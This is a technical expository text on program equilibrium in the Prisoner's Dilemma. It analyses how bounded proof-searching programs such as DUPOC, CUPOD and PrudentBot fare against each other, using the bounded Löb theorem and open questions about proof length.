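3. B searches up to n symbols plus the allowance for A's source code. The n symbols have room for log n and the constant. A's source code contains the number m, so it is longer than log m, and the allowance is therefore more than 6f(m). This has room for 4f(k) and 2 log m.
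4. So B finds the proof that A cooperates, and B cooperates. By a similar calculation, A finds the proof that B cooperates, and A cooperates.
5. This works for all m and n above k, so p(k) is true.

So if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p(k) therefore holds for every k above some threshold.

The same calculation shows when DUPOC can do without the allowance. The smaller budget then has to hold the entire proof, including the digits of the larger budget. It can do so if these digits take up only a small fraction of it. For plain DUPOC(m) and DUPOC(n) that meet this condition, the outcomes are:

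| Budgets | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both above the threshold | Both cooperate | 2 each |
| One above, one below | Both cooperate if each has the proof it needs within its budget; otherwise both defect | 2 each or 1 each |
| Both below | The same as when only one is below | 2 each or 1 each |

The lower rows are indefinite because the threshold only marks where the guarantee begins, but some cases below the threshold are clear. DUPOC(10), which is too limited to cooperate even with CooperateBot, defects against DUPOC(n) for every n, and DUPOC(n) defects too. Raising n doesn't help because DUPOC(10) still can't find the proof it needs.

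Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. The general problem is to determine how many symbols the shortest proof of p can require when □p → p has a proof with k symbols. As a first step, Levine suggests running bounded proof searches for two given programs in a weak system and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

Levine also asks whether the threshold r grows only polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions. This matters for unequal opponents because r depends on the designs A and B. If r grew much faster, a program with an enormous budget could still fall short of it against an opponent with only moderately complicated code.

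### Different proof systems

Critch's theorem assumes that both programs use the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues gave the condition under which unbounded FairBots with different proof systems cooperate, and the derivation differs only slightly from the one for a shared system.

Let FairBot A search for proofs in one system and FairBot B in another. Write □ᴬ and □ᴮ for provability in these two systems. Suppose that both extend a common base system, such as Peano Arithmetic, and write □ for provability in the base. Let a be the sentence "A cooperates with B" and b the sentence "B cooperates with A". The base system can prove:

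- □ᴬb → a, from the source code of A.
- □ᴮa → b, from the source code of B.
- □q → □ᴬq and □q → □ᴮq for every sentence q, since both systems extend the base.

The following argument can be carried out inside the base system. If "a and b" is provable in the base, then b is provable in the base and therefore in A's system, so A cooperates. Likewise, a is provable in B's system, so B cooperates. The base system therefore proves □(a and b) → (a and b), and by Löb's theorem it proves "a and b". Both larger systems prove everything the base proves, so each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

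The base must itself prove that the two systems extend it, because the step from □b to □ᴬb takes place inside the base. This is easy when a system only adds axioms to the base, since every proof in the base is then also, symbol for symbol, a proof in the larger system. If the two systems express arithmetic differently, one has to translate the proof, and if the searches are bounded, the translated proof must still fit within the budget.

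Suppose two FairBots, A and B, reason from different axioms. A uses Peano Arithmetic, and B uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. B can prove things that A can't, including that some of A's searches will fail, but nothing in FairBot's code makes it defect because of this. The two cooperate because of a proof that both can find, which doesn't use the extra axiom. Even a false added axiom would not stop them from cooperating with each other, although it could let other opponents exploit the program that relies on it.

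### When the agent simulates the predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a problem, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, in which an agent does worse because it has more computing power. He derived it from Prisoner's Dilemma examples that others had already discussed, but stated it as a version of Newcomb's problem. There, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

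Drescher's predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it works out what is in the closed box before it chooses. Whatever the answer is, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that predictably took one box would have gotten $1,000,000.

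In a formal version, the predictor searches for proofs of up to N symbols and the agent searches for proofs of up to M symbols, where M is much larger. The predictor also has an axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. It reasons that the agent will find the amount X in the closed box, and will therefore prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + 1,000. To take only one box, the agent would also have to prove that one box yields more than X + 1,000, which would contradict its first proof. The axiom rules this out, so the predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes.

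One objection to this version was that the extra axiom gives the predictor an unfair advantage, since adding a matching axiom about the predictor to the agent's system would make both systems inconsistent. Another was that the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof. LessWrong's index page for the problem, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, lists a separate post on whether the problem is "fair".

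Neither complaint applies if the predictor fills the closed box exactly when it finds a proof, of at most N symbols, that the agent will take only that box. The predictor then doesn't have to prove that the agent will take both boxes, so it doesn't need the extra axiom. It is also equivalent to DUPOC(N), with filling the box as cooperation and leaving it empty as defection.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a strong program runs DUPOC(k) to the end and then chooses the action with the higher payoff. Defecting scores one point more whatever DUPOC(k) does, so the strong program would defect even without the simulation. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that the strong program cooperates. Because the strong program defects and the proof system is sound, no such proof exists, so DUPOC(k) also defects and each player gets 1.

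The strong program mistakenly treats DUPOC(k)'s action as fixed, when that action depends on what DUPOC(k) can prove about the strong program. Critch discusses the same mistake for two FairBots that run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their actions at the same moment. Neither could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to defection, because FairBot is unexploitable regardless of the causal relations between the rooms. The switch might seem to work because what one FairBot prints has no causal effect on what the other prints.

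### Simulation without defection

A strong program can run DUPOC(k) to the end and still cooperate with it. Suppose it copies whatever DUPOC(k) does instead of looking for the more profitable reply. Let p(k) be the sentence "the copying program cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates. The copying program then cooperates too, so p(k) is true. The same argument works for every k, so by the bounded Löb theorem the two programs cooperate when k is large.

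The proof of cooperation relies only on the fact that one program copies the other, which anyone can see in the source code. It doesn't reproduce any of the simulation, which may be astronomically long. The copying program can't be exploited, because its action always matches its opponent's.

Copying works here because DUPOC(k) never simulates its opponent. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers DUPOC alongside the ε-grounded FairBot, a copying program that skips the simulation and cooperates with a small probability ε, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. The argument for the plain copying program against DUPOC(k) also applies to the ε-grounded FairBot. If DUPOC(k) proves that the FairBot is certain to cooperate, DUPOC(k) cooperates, and the FairBot then cooperates whether or not it runs the simulation.

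### Who has to be legible?

Critch, Dennis and Russell use the term legible cooperation for cooperation that the opponent can verify within its own budget. DUPOC(k) cooperates only in return for legible cooperation. The table shows how strong programs with different decision rules fare against DUPOC(k) when k is large.

| What the strong program does | Its action | DUPOC(k)'s action | Payoffs (strong program, DUPOC(k)) |
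|---|---|---|---|
| Runs DUPOC(k) and picks the more profitable reply | D | D | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates, but for reasons that don't fit into k symbols | C | D | 0, 3 |
| Runs DUPOC(k) and copies its action | C | C | 2, 2 |
| Uses DUPOC's own rule with a larger budget | C | C | 2, 2 |
| Always cooperates | C | C | 2, 2 |

An example for the second row is a program that carries out a vast calculation and cooperates only if the result is even. The result is even, but no short argument shows this. The program therefore cooperates, but DUPOC(k) can't tell that it will, so the program gets 0. Critch and colleagues make the same point about opponents written in "spaghetti code", which DUPOC can't analyze efficiently and therefore doesn't reward.

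Since DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, no program can get more than 2 against it, and the only way to get 2 is to cooperate in a way it can verify. The stronger program has to do most of the adapting, because it can choose a simpler way of deciding, while the weaker one can't verify anything that requires more than k symbols. The stronger program has less trouble verifying the weaker one. If a weak program computes for ten thousand steps and then cooperates, a DUPOC with a large enough budget can prove this by going through the steps one at a time.

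The weaker program must make its cooperation conditional. If its player had submitted CooperateBot, the strong program that picks the more profitable reply would defect and get 3. Against DUPOC(k), that strong program gets only 1, because DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof. Critch and colleagues add that DUPOC rewards programs for rewarding legible cooperation, since it cooperates with every G-fair program once the budgets are large enough. They leave open the conditions under which a population containing DUPOCs would evolve until all its members were G-fair.

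A weak program could check for a simple sign of cooperation much more easily than it could find a proof. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated if the opponent's text contained a certain string, meaning roughly that it would cooperate, and defected otherwise. Filan doubts that this makes sense if one thinks hard about it, but he considers simple checks of the text better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent. A strong program could exploit such checks by including the string and defecting anyway, which would get it 3. This wouldn't work against DUPOC, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

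### Can the stronger program reason its way out?

So far the remedy has been for the player to submit a different program. Much of the discussion of Drescher's problem is about how an agent could arrive at the better choice when it decides for itself, by working out which action leads to the best outcome.

It might help to give the agent axioms that let it trust the predictor. Suppose the agent searches a limited number of proofs in set theory, which proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound, while the predictor searches all proofs in Peano Arithmetic. The agent can prove that the closed box is full exactly when it takes only that box. If the predictor proves that the agent will take one box, then it will, because Peano Arithmetic is sound. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, Peano Arithmetic can prove it by going through the agent's finite computation. So the agent proves that taking one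 box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box.

If the predictor instead has the stronger axioms and the agent has the longer search, the agent takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a post that credits its idea to Jessica Taylor, calls the two patterns "agent-trusts-predictor" and "agent-simulates-predictor" and notes that one can construct them at various levels of idealization.

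The losing agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that it has no reason to trust the predictor. But trust would not be enough against DUPOC(k). With stronger axioms, a strong program could prove that DUPOC(k) cooperates only if the strong program does. It would also have to prove that DUPOC(k) will cooperate if it does, which is true only if a proof of the strong program's cooperation fits into k symbols. The predictor had no such limit because it searched all proofs.

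Another proposal is for the strong program to choose before it has worked out its opponent's move. If it stops reasoning early, its computation is short enough for a weaker program to verify. But a program that stops early and cooperates unconditionally gets 0 against DefectBot. It should stop only once it has established that the opponent will cooperate in return, and it is doubtful that such a moment exists.

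The program would have to stop reasoning early enough for the opponent to prove what it does. It would also have to continue long enough to establish that the opponent's short proofs about it are correct, or □ₙp → p, where p says that the program cooperates. It can do this by checking all strings of up to n symbols, but then it has in effect run the opponent to the end. If it has a much shorter proof that works for every n, the bounded Löb theorem turns this into a proof of p, so the program no longer has a choice. A program that weighs its actions by searching for longer and longer proofs will therefore probably miss the right time to stop. DUPOC and the copying program don't need to find that time, because their code commits them from the start to a conditional rule that protects them from defectors.

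*The Commitment Races problem*, another online post, describes a further difficulty with early commitment. Agents learn about one another gradually, while already making choices. An agent that learns of someone else's commitment before making its own will tend to give in to it, so each has a reason to commit as soon as possible. But an agent that commits early has had little time to think about the game or what other programs will do, and it may commit to something harmful.

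In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a commitment to DUPOC's rule doesn't start such a race, because it offers the other player a payoff of 2, the most anyone can get against an unexploitable program. Games in which players divide something are harder. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example that Soares and Fallenstein took from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number as payment. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

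A human who knows that the agent predicts well can write 9. The agent foresees this, and the best it can do is write 1, so the better predictor gets 1 and the weaker player gets 9. This doesn't happen in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can simulate the other always wins. Where it does happen, the agent has the same problem as the strong program facing DUPOC(k), because it treats the other player's move as settled and adjusts to it.

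The agent could commit to writing 5 whatever the human does. If the human can verify this, their best reply is also 5, and the agent's payment rises from 1 to 5. If they can't, they may still write 9, and then the numbers add up to 14 and both receive nothing.

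## Can a program prove that another program's search will fail?

FairBot and DUPOC(k) cooperate when they find a proof, so showing that two of them cooperate only requires showing that certain proofs exist. Some programs, such as PrudentBot, also depend on showing that a proof does not exist.

### PrudentBot's two tests

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit CooperateBot, and they defend this with the example of a cold virus. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but this is very unlikely. This can be written as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

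PrudentBot cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The first test makes both PrudentBot and FairBot unexploitable. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

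The second test has to involve a third program. Suppose a modal agent X bases its decision only on what is provable about its opponent's action against X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too, so X treats the two alike and cooperates with both.

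### Why the second test needs a stronger system

In the level-by-level calculation, PA couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because this is false at level 0. "PA is consistent" is also false at level 0 and true from level 1 on. If we add it as an axiom, level 0 no longer counts, so PA+1 proves whatever is true at every level from 1 on, including that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

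When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the second test therefore succeeds at every level. The outcome then depends only on the first test, so the match goes as it would between two FairBots, and both programs cooperate at every level.

Suppose PrudentBot used PA for both tests. At level 1, the second test fails because FairBot cooperated with DefectBot at level 0, so this PA-only version defects. FairBot then defects from level 2 on. The PA-only version also defects against itself.

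| Match (first program's action, then the second's) | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| PA-only version, FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| PA-only version, itself | C, C | D, D | D, D |

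In the match with CooperateBot, PrudentBot cooperates at level 1 because its second test excludes level 0, the only level below 1. So even PA+1 can't prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The proof requires PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent and therefore excludes levels 0 and 1.

Barasz and colleagues point out that using a much stronger system for the second test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no risk, since the first test alone protects it from defectors. One is the FairBot variant that cooperates if it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable. This variant cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2 on. PA+1 can't prove that the variant defects against DefectBot, so the original PrudentBot defects against the variant and each gets 1. With PA+2 in the second test, the two cooperate and each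 gets 2.

No amount of strengthening the proof system is enough for every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, whose K-th member cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, but an opponent that requires proof of cooperation must also prove that consistency, which PA+K can't do. They claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, though they only sketch the proof.

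### Masquerade

An earlier design, Masquerade, had the same problem. Masquerade uses a few simple programs, such as DefectBot and FairBot, as masks. For each mask, it tries to prove what the mask and the opponent would do against each other. It picks the mask with the best payoff and then tries to prove that the opponent makes the same move against Masquerade as against the mask. If it succeeds, it plays the mask's move.

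To evaluate the DefectBot mask against FairBot, Masquerade has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It can easily prove that DefectBot defects, but it also has to prove that FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. A program that searches for proofs in the same system as FairBot can't do that.

Its designer first tried to get around this by having FairBot search for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that its opponent defects at the same time, and copy whichever action it proved first. Against DefectBot, this program would stop when it found the easy proof that DefectBot defects. But two copies of it might find a proof of mutual defection before a proof of mutual cooperation, depending on the order in which they searched.

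The second idea was to search at first only for proofs of cooperation, for long enough that Löb's argument would succeed, and then to search for proofs of either cooperation or defection. Against DefectBot, this program finds no proof of cooperation in the first stage and soon afterwards finds a proof that DefectBot defects. Another program can verify this move by checking only the proofs considered up to that point. Their number barely depends on the first program's total budget, so a program with a large enough budget can check them all. The designer informally sketched an argument that a similarly revised Masquerade would exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with both the revised FairBot and itself.

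### A failed search and a short proof that it failed

If a search limited to strings of up to k symbols fails, its failure can always be proved, if only by checking every one of those strings. We can call such a proof a certificate. Another program can use the certificate only if it is short enough for that program to find.

Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three statements about a sentence p and a budget k. They write S for their proof system, an extension of Peano Arithmetic.

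- p has no proof of at most k symbols.
- The negation of p has a proof of at most k symbols.
- S proves, at whatever length, that p has no proof of at most k symbols.

Because S is sound, the second and third statements each imply the first. The first also implies the third, by checking every string. But the first doesn't imply the second, since p may be true but hard to prove. The first also doesn't imply that the certificate in the third statement has at most k symbols.

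Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that some certificates must be longer than the search they describe. When AntiBot plays against itself, it searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects.

1. Suppose AntiBot finds a proof that it defects. Since S is sound, it does defect. But finding the proof makes it cooperate, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists within k symbols.
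2. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is true, but has no proof of at most k symbols.
3. Now suppose that whenever a search of budget k failed, S could prove within k symbols what the program did as a result. Then S would have a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, which step 1 ruled out.

A longer proof does exist, because S can go through AntiBot's whole computation. The example doesn't establish how much longer than k the proof must be. It also doesn't rule out short certificates for other programs, since AntiBot is built to contradict the sentence it searches for.

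### DUPOC against CupodTrollBot

A match between DUPOC(k) and CupodTrollBot depends on a certificate that involves no such self-contradiction. CUPOD(k), "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", is the mirror image of DUPOC(k). CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is, character for character, CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD(k). DUPOC(k) is not CUPOD(k), so no such proof exists, the search fails, and CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) at every budget. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof of that cooperation and has only k symbols in which to write it. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its own search, also of budget k, fails.

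A short proof can show that DUPOC(k) isn't CUPOD(k) by comparing their texts, but this doesn't prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. CupodTrollBot acts on whether a proof exists, so DUPOC(k) also has to prove that S has no short proof of the false statement that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k). If CupodTrollBot compared the texts directly, its cooperation would be easy to prove, and both DUPOC(k) and CupodTrollBot would cooperate once k was large.

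| Does a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates fit into k symbols? | DUPOC(k)'s action | CupodTrollBot's action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | C | C | 2, 2 |
| No | D | C | 3, 0 |

(Duclaux and colleagues count mutual defection as 0 and cooperating with a defector as −1, which makes no difference to what the programs do.)

DUPOC(k)'s player gains a point if the proof doesn't fit within the length limit. The player who submitted CupodTrollBot gets 0 for cooperating in a way that DUPOC(k) can't verify.

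### Proving consistency up to a given length

Write Con(n) for the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC(k) can find its proof about CupodTrollBot, then S has an unexpectedly short proof of Con(n), for an n just below k. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. Suppose S proves within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC(k).
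2. CupodTrollBot cooperates only if its search fails. So a few more lines prove that "DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k)" has no proof of at most k symbols.
3. From a contradiction, one can derive any sentence in a few lines. If S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k, it would therefore also have a proof of at most k symbols that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k).
4. By step 2, it has no such proof. So S has no contradiction of that length, which is what Con(n) states.

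The extra lines must include the number k, so they add a small amount of length that grows with the number of digits in k. The resulting proof of Con(n) is only slightly longer than n.

S can prove Con(n) for each particular n, although it can't prove its full consistency. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result by Friedman (unpublished, 1979) and Pudlák (1986) that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0.

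This lower bound doesn't determine the outcome of the match. If ε were 1/2, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols, so it could still fit within a budget of a million. DUPOC(k) would certainly fail only if the lower bound were noticeably larger than n.

An upper bound would also have to be very tight. A proof that checks every string is enormously long. A cleverer proof may be far shorter, but even one of 2n symbols would be too long for DUPOC(k). A result that puts the length at some power or multiple of n therefore might not determine the outcome of the match. Duclaux and colleagues write that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols.

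### Hinges

Duclaux and colleagues call a match a floor if its outcome depends on this question. A floor's hinge is the statement that a certain true sentence has a proof within the budget. For DUPOC(k) against CupodTrollBot, the hinge is "DUPOC(k) has a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates". Whether the hinge is true determines the floor's outcome. If it were true, S would have a proof of Con(n) with only about n symbols.

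In their collection of 12 programs, 9 of the 78 pairs are floors, and they settle the other 69. Not all the floors involve programs designed to cause trouble. DBot, for example, runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does there. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with it. But to prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOC(k) has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails, which again requires a certificate for a search of budget k.

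Critch and colleagues left open what happens when CUPOD(k) plays against a program that tests whether its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Duclaux and colleagues find that the outcome depends on two conditions and is different in each of three cases.

For their other calculations, including simulations of populations of programs, they assume by default that every hinge is false, then repeat the calculations assuming every hinge is true. They present this default as a convention, and none of their theorems depends on it.

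### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues listed a bounded version of PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues construct one that uses S for both tests and limits each proof search to k symbols. It cooperates if it proves both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

| Opponent | Unbounded PrudentBot | Bounded, if the hinge is false | Bounded, if the hinge is true |
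|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot, or DUPOC(k) in the bounded case | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| Itself | C, C | D, D | C, C |

The bounded PrudentBot is still unexploitable and gets 3 against CooperateBot. Its second test needs a certificate that a search of budget k fails, so whether it cooperates with DUPOC(k) or with itself depends on whether that certificate fits in its own budget. If the certificate doesn't fit, PrudentBot defects. DUPOC(k) then can't find a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

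### A larger budget for the second test

PrudentBot could instead keep the budget k for its first test and use a much larger budget K for the second. *Yet More Modal Combat*, an online post about a related agent that uses a weak and a strong proof system, mentions the possibility of using one system with two very different proof lengths.

Suppose this PrudentBot plays DUPOC(k). Its second test requires a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot. One such proof lists every string of up to k symbols and checks that none of them proves that DefectBot cooperates. With 100 different characters, there are more than 10²ᵏ such strings, so K must be even larger for this proof to fit. If k is one million, K must have more than two million digits.

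PrudentBot then passes DUPOC(k), but DUPOC(k) also has to prove, within its own k symbols, that PrudentBot cooperates. It has no room for the list. Fortunately, it only has to prove that PrudentBot's second search succeeds, and there is a short argument for this:

- If there is no proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates, the list is a proof of that fact, and PrudentBot finds it or a shorter one within K symbols.
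- If there is such a proof, S contradicts itself, because it also proves that DefectBot defects. S then proves every sentence, including the one that PrudentBot is looking for, with a proof only slightly longer than k.

The second search succeeds in both cases, so S doesn't have to prove which case holds, and therefore doesn't have to prove its own consistency. Once the second test is settled, PrudentBot's decision depends only on its first test. The bounded Löb theorem should then imply cooperation for large k, as it does for two copies of DUPOC(k).

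The same reasoning should work for two copies of this PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot as soon as its first search fails, so the other copy only needs a certificate for a search with budget k rather than K.

This is only an outline. A full proof would have to give a definite rule for calculating K from k, and show that S can prove both cases for all k at once and that the combined argument fits into DUPOC(k)'s budget. Duclaux and colleagues don't consider this version.

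Even a huge K helps only against opponents with much smaller budgets. If the opponent's budget grows by 10 symbols, the list becomes about 10²⁰ times as long. A shorter proof of Con(n) would help a lot, even if it were too long to settle the hinges. If Con(n) had a proof of n² symbols, for example, a K of somewhat over a trillion would be enough for a k of one million.

The other option is to keep the stronger system that the original PrudentBot used. A bounded PrudentBot could use S for its first test and S plus the axiom "S is consistent" for its second. Duclaux and colleagues write that bounded programs have no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget, but this is true only if all programs search for proofs in S, as they do in that framework.

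The axiom rules out contradictions of every length, so a single proof shows that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot for every k. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only the symbols needed to write k. The second test would then fit easily into a budget of k, even against opponents with far larger budgets, as long as those opponents also search in S. An opponent that searches in the stronger system would require a further axiom, just as some opponents of the unbounded PrudentBot require PA+2.

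### Which results about modal agents survive a budget?

Barasz and colleagues claimed, in both their paper and its workshop version, that all of their theorems hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. In 2022, Critch and colleagues considered it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to establish bounded versions of all modal agents, although they thought the approach very promising.

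| Result for unbounded programs | With budgets |
|---|---|
| FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable | True at every budget |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | True at every budget |
| FairBot cooperates with itself | True for large budgets |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself | Open if both tests use the same system and the same budget |
| One can calculate the actions of any two modal agents from their formulas | No general version established |

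The first two results need only soundness, since a false sentence has no proof of any length. FairBot's cooperation with itself follows from the bounded Löb theorem. PrudentBot's cooperation may well also have a bounded version, if "the right parameters" include a much larger second budget or an extra axiom. But limiting every search in the original definition to k symbols is not enough to get it.

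The general method is harder to carry over to programs with budgets because the level-by-level calculation uses the same box everywhere, while budgets give each box its own limit. These limits also change during a proof, because proving that an n-symbol proof exists may take up to E(n) symbols. Two programs described by the same formulas can therefore behave differently depending on their budgets. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC at every budget, but DUPOC is certain to cooperate only if its budget is large enough to check CupodTrollBot's entire search.

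## What should a program do when its search finds nothing?

A search stalls when it reaches its budget without finding the proof it was looking for. The program then takes its default action, which for DUPOC(k) is to defect. CUPOD(k), "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

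DUPOC(k) is unexploitable at every budget, while CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent as long as the proof system is sound, because it defects only when it has proved that its opponent defects.

With large budgets, two CUPODs defect and get 1 each, while two DUPOCs cooperate and get 2 each. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect the opposite, that CUPODs will reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOCs.

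### Why two CUPODs defect

The result for CUPOD, like the one for DUPOC, follows from the bounded Löb theorem. Let p(k) be the sentence "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)".

1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. When CUPOD(k) plays against a copy of itself, this is the proof it searches for, so it finds it.
3. CUPOD(k) then defects, which makes p(k) true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 follow from the source code in the same way for every k, so the system can prove them for all k at once. By the bounded Löb theorem, p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

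The default action does not affect either result, because every search finds a proof. The outcome depends on which sentence the programs try to prove. CUPODs look for a proof of defection, and since finding one would make them defect, such a proof exists.

The default does matter when budgets are small. CUPOD(10) can't write down the sentence it is trying to prove, so two copies of it find no proof, cooperate by default, and get 2 each. Two copies of DUPOC(10) also find no proof, but they defect by default and get 1 each. Raising the budget far enough lowers each CUPOD player's payoff to 1 and raises each DUPOC player's to 2.

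Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions. Two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their rules and procedures to each other, a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first replace CUPOD-like policies with DUPOC-like ones.

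A program can cooperate by default without this problem. For example, a two-stage program first searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. Otherwise it searches for a proof that the opponent defects, and defects if it finds one. If neither search finds a proof, it cooperates. For large k, two copies of this program cooperate by the same argument as two DUPOCs. The argument for defection fails because a proof of defection makes the program defect only if its first search has already failed, and the system would have to prove that too. The revised FairBot in the work on Masquerade relied on the same order of searches.

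Critch and colleagues defined another program with a cooperative default, DIMCID(k), which defects if it proves the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. They said that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID(k) defects against any given opponent, including CooperateBot, once k is large enough.

This is because in logic an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A few more lines therefore turn a proof that DIMCID defects into a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". DIMCID defects when it finds a proof of that statement, so a short proof that it defects would make it defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it does defect, whatever the opponent does.

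### Defection that is too hard to prove

A proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 symbols, so CUPOD(10) doesn't find one, cooperates, and gets 0. With a budget of a billion symbols, CUPOD finds a proof and defects, so each player gets 1.

A larger budget solves the problem with DefectBot, but other opponents can exploit CUPOD at any budget. One such opponent is an adaptation of AntiBot, which Duclaux and colleagues used to show that some failed searches have no short certificate. The opponent reads k from CUPOD(k)'s source code and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will itself defect against CUPOD(k). If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects.

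As with AntiBot, soundness rules out such a proof, so the opponent's search finds nothing and it defects. CUPOD(k) searches for the same proof, also finds nothing, and cooperates. CUPOD's player gets 0 and the opponent's player gets 3. We can call this hidden defection, meaning defection that the other program can't prove within its budget. The opponent here has to search as many strings as CUPOD does, but it could also hide its defection by making its move depend on the result of some other long calculation.

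An opponent can hide cooperation from DUPOC(k) in similar ways, but doing so lowers its player's payoff from 2 to 0, whereas hiding defection from CUPOD raises it from 1 to 3. Players therefore have a reason to write clear code when facing DUPOC and code that is hard to analyse when facing CUPOD.

It also follows that no program equilibrium contains CUPOD(k), for any k. The other player can always get 3 by submitting the program just described, so they must get 3 in any equilibrium with CUPOD(k). CUPOD's player then gets 0 and could get at least 1 by switching to DefectBot.

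### DUPOC against CUPOD

In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k) with a large k, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Both programs' guarantees exclude the same outcome, in which DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. Three outcomes remain:

| DUPOC(k), CUPOD(k) | How it would come about | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | DUPOC proves that CUPOD's search stalls | 2, 2 |
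| D, D | CUPOD proves that DUPOC's search stalls | 1, 1 |
| D, C | Both searches stall | 3, 0 |

Ruling out the first two rows seems to require knowing whether a program can prove, within k symbols, that another search of budget k fails. This is an open question about proof length, and the outcomes of other matches depend on it.

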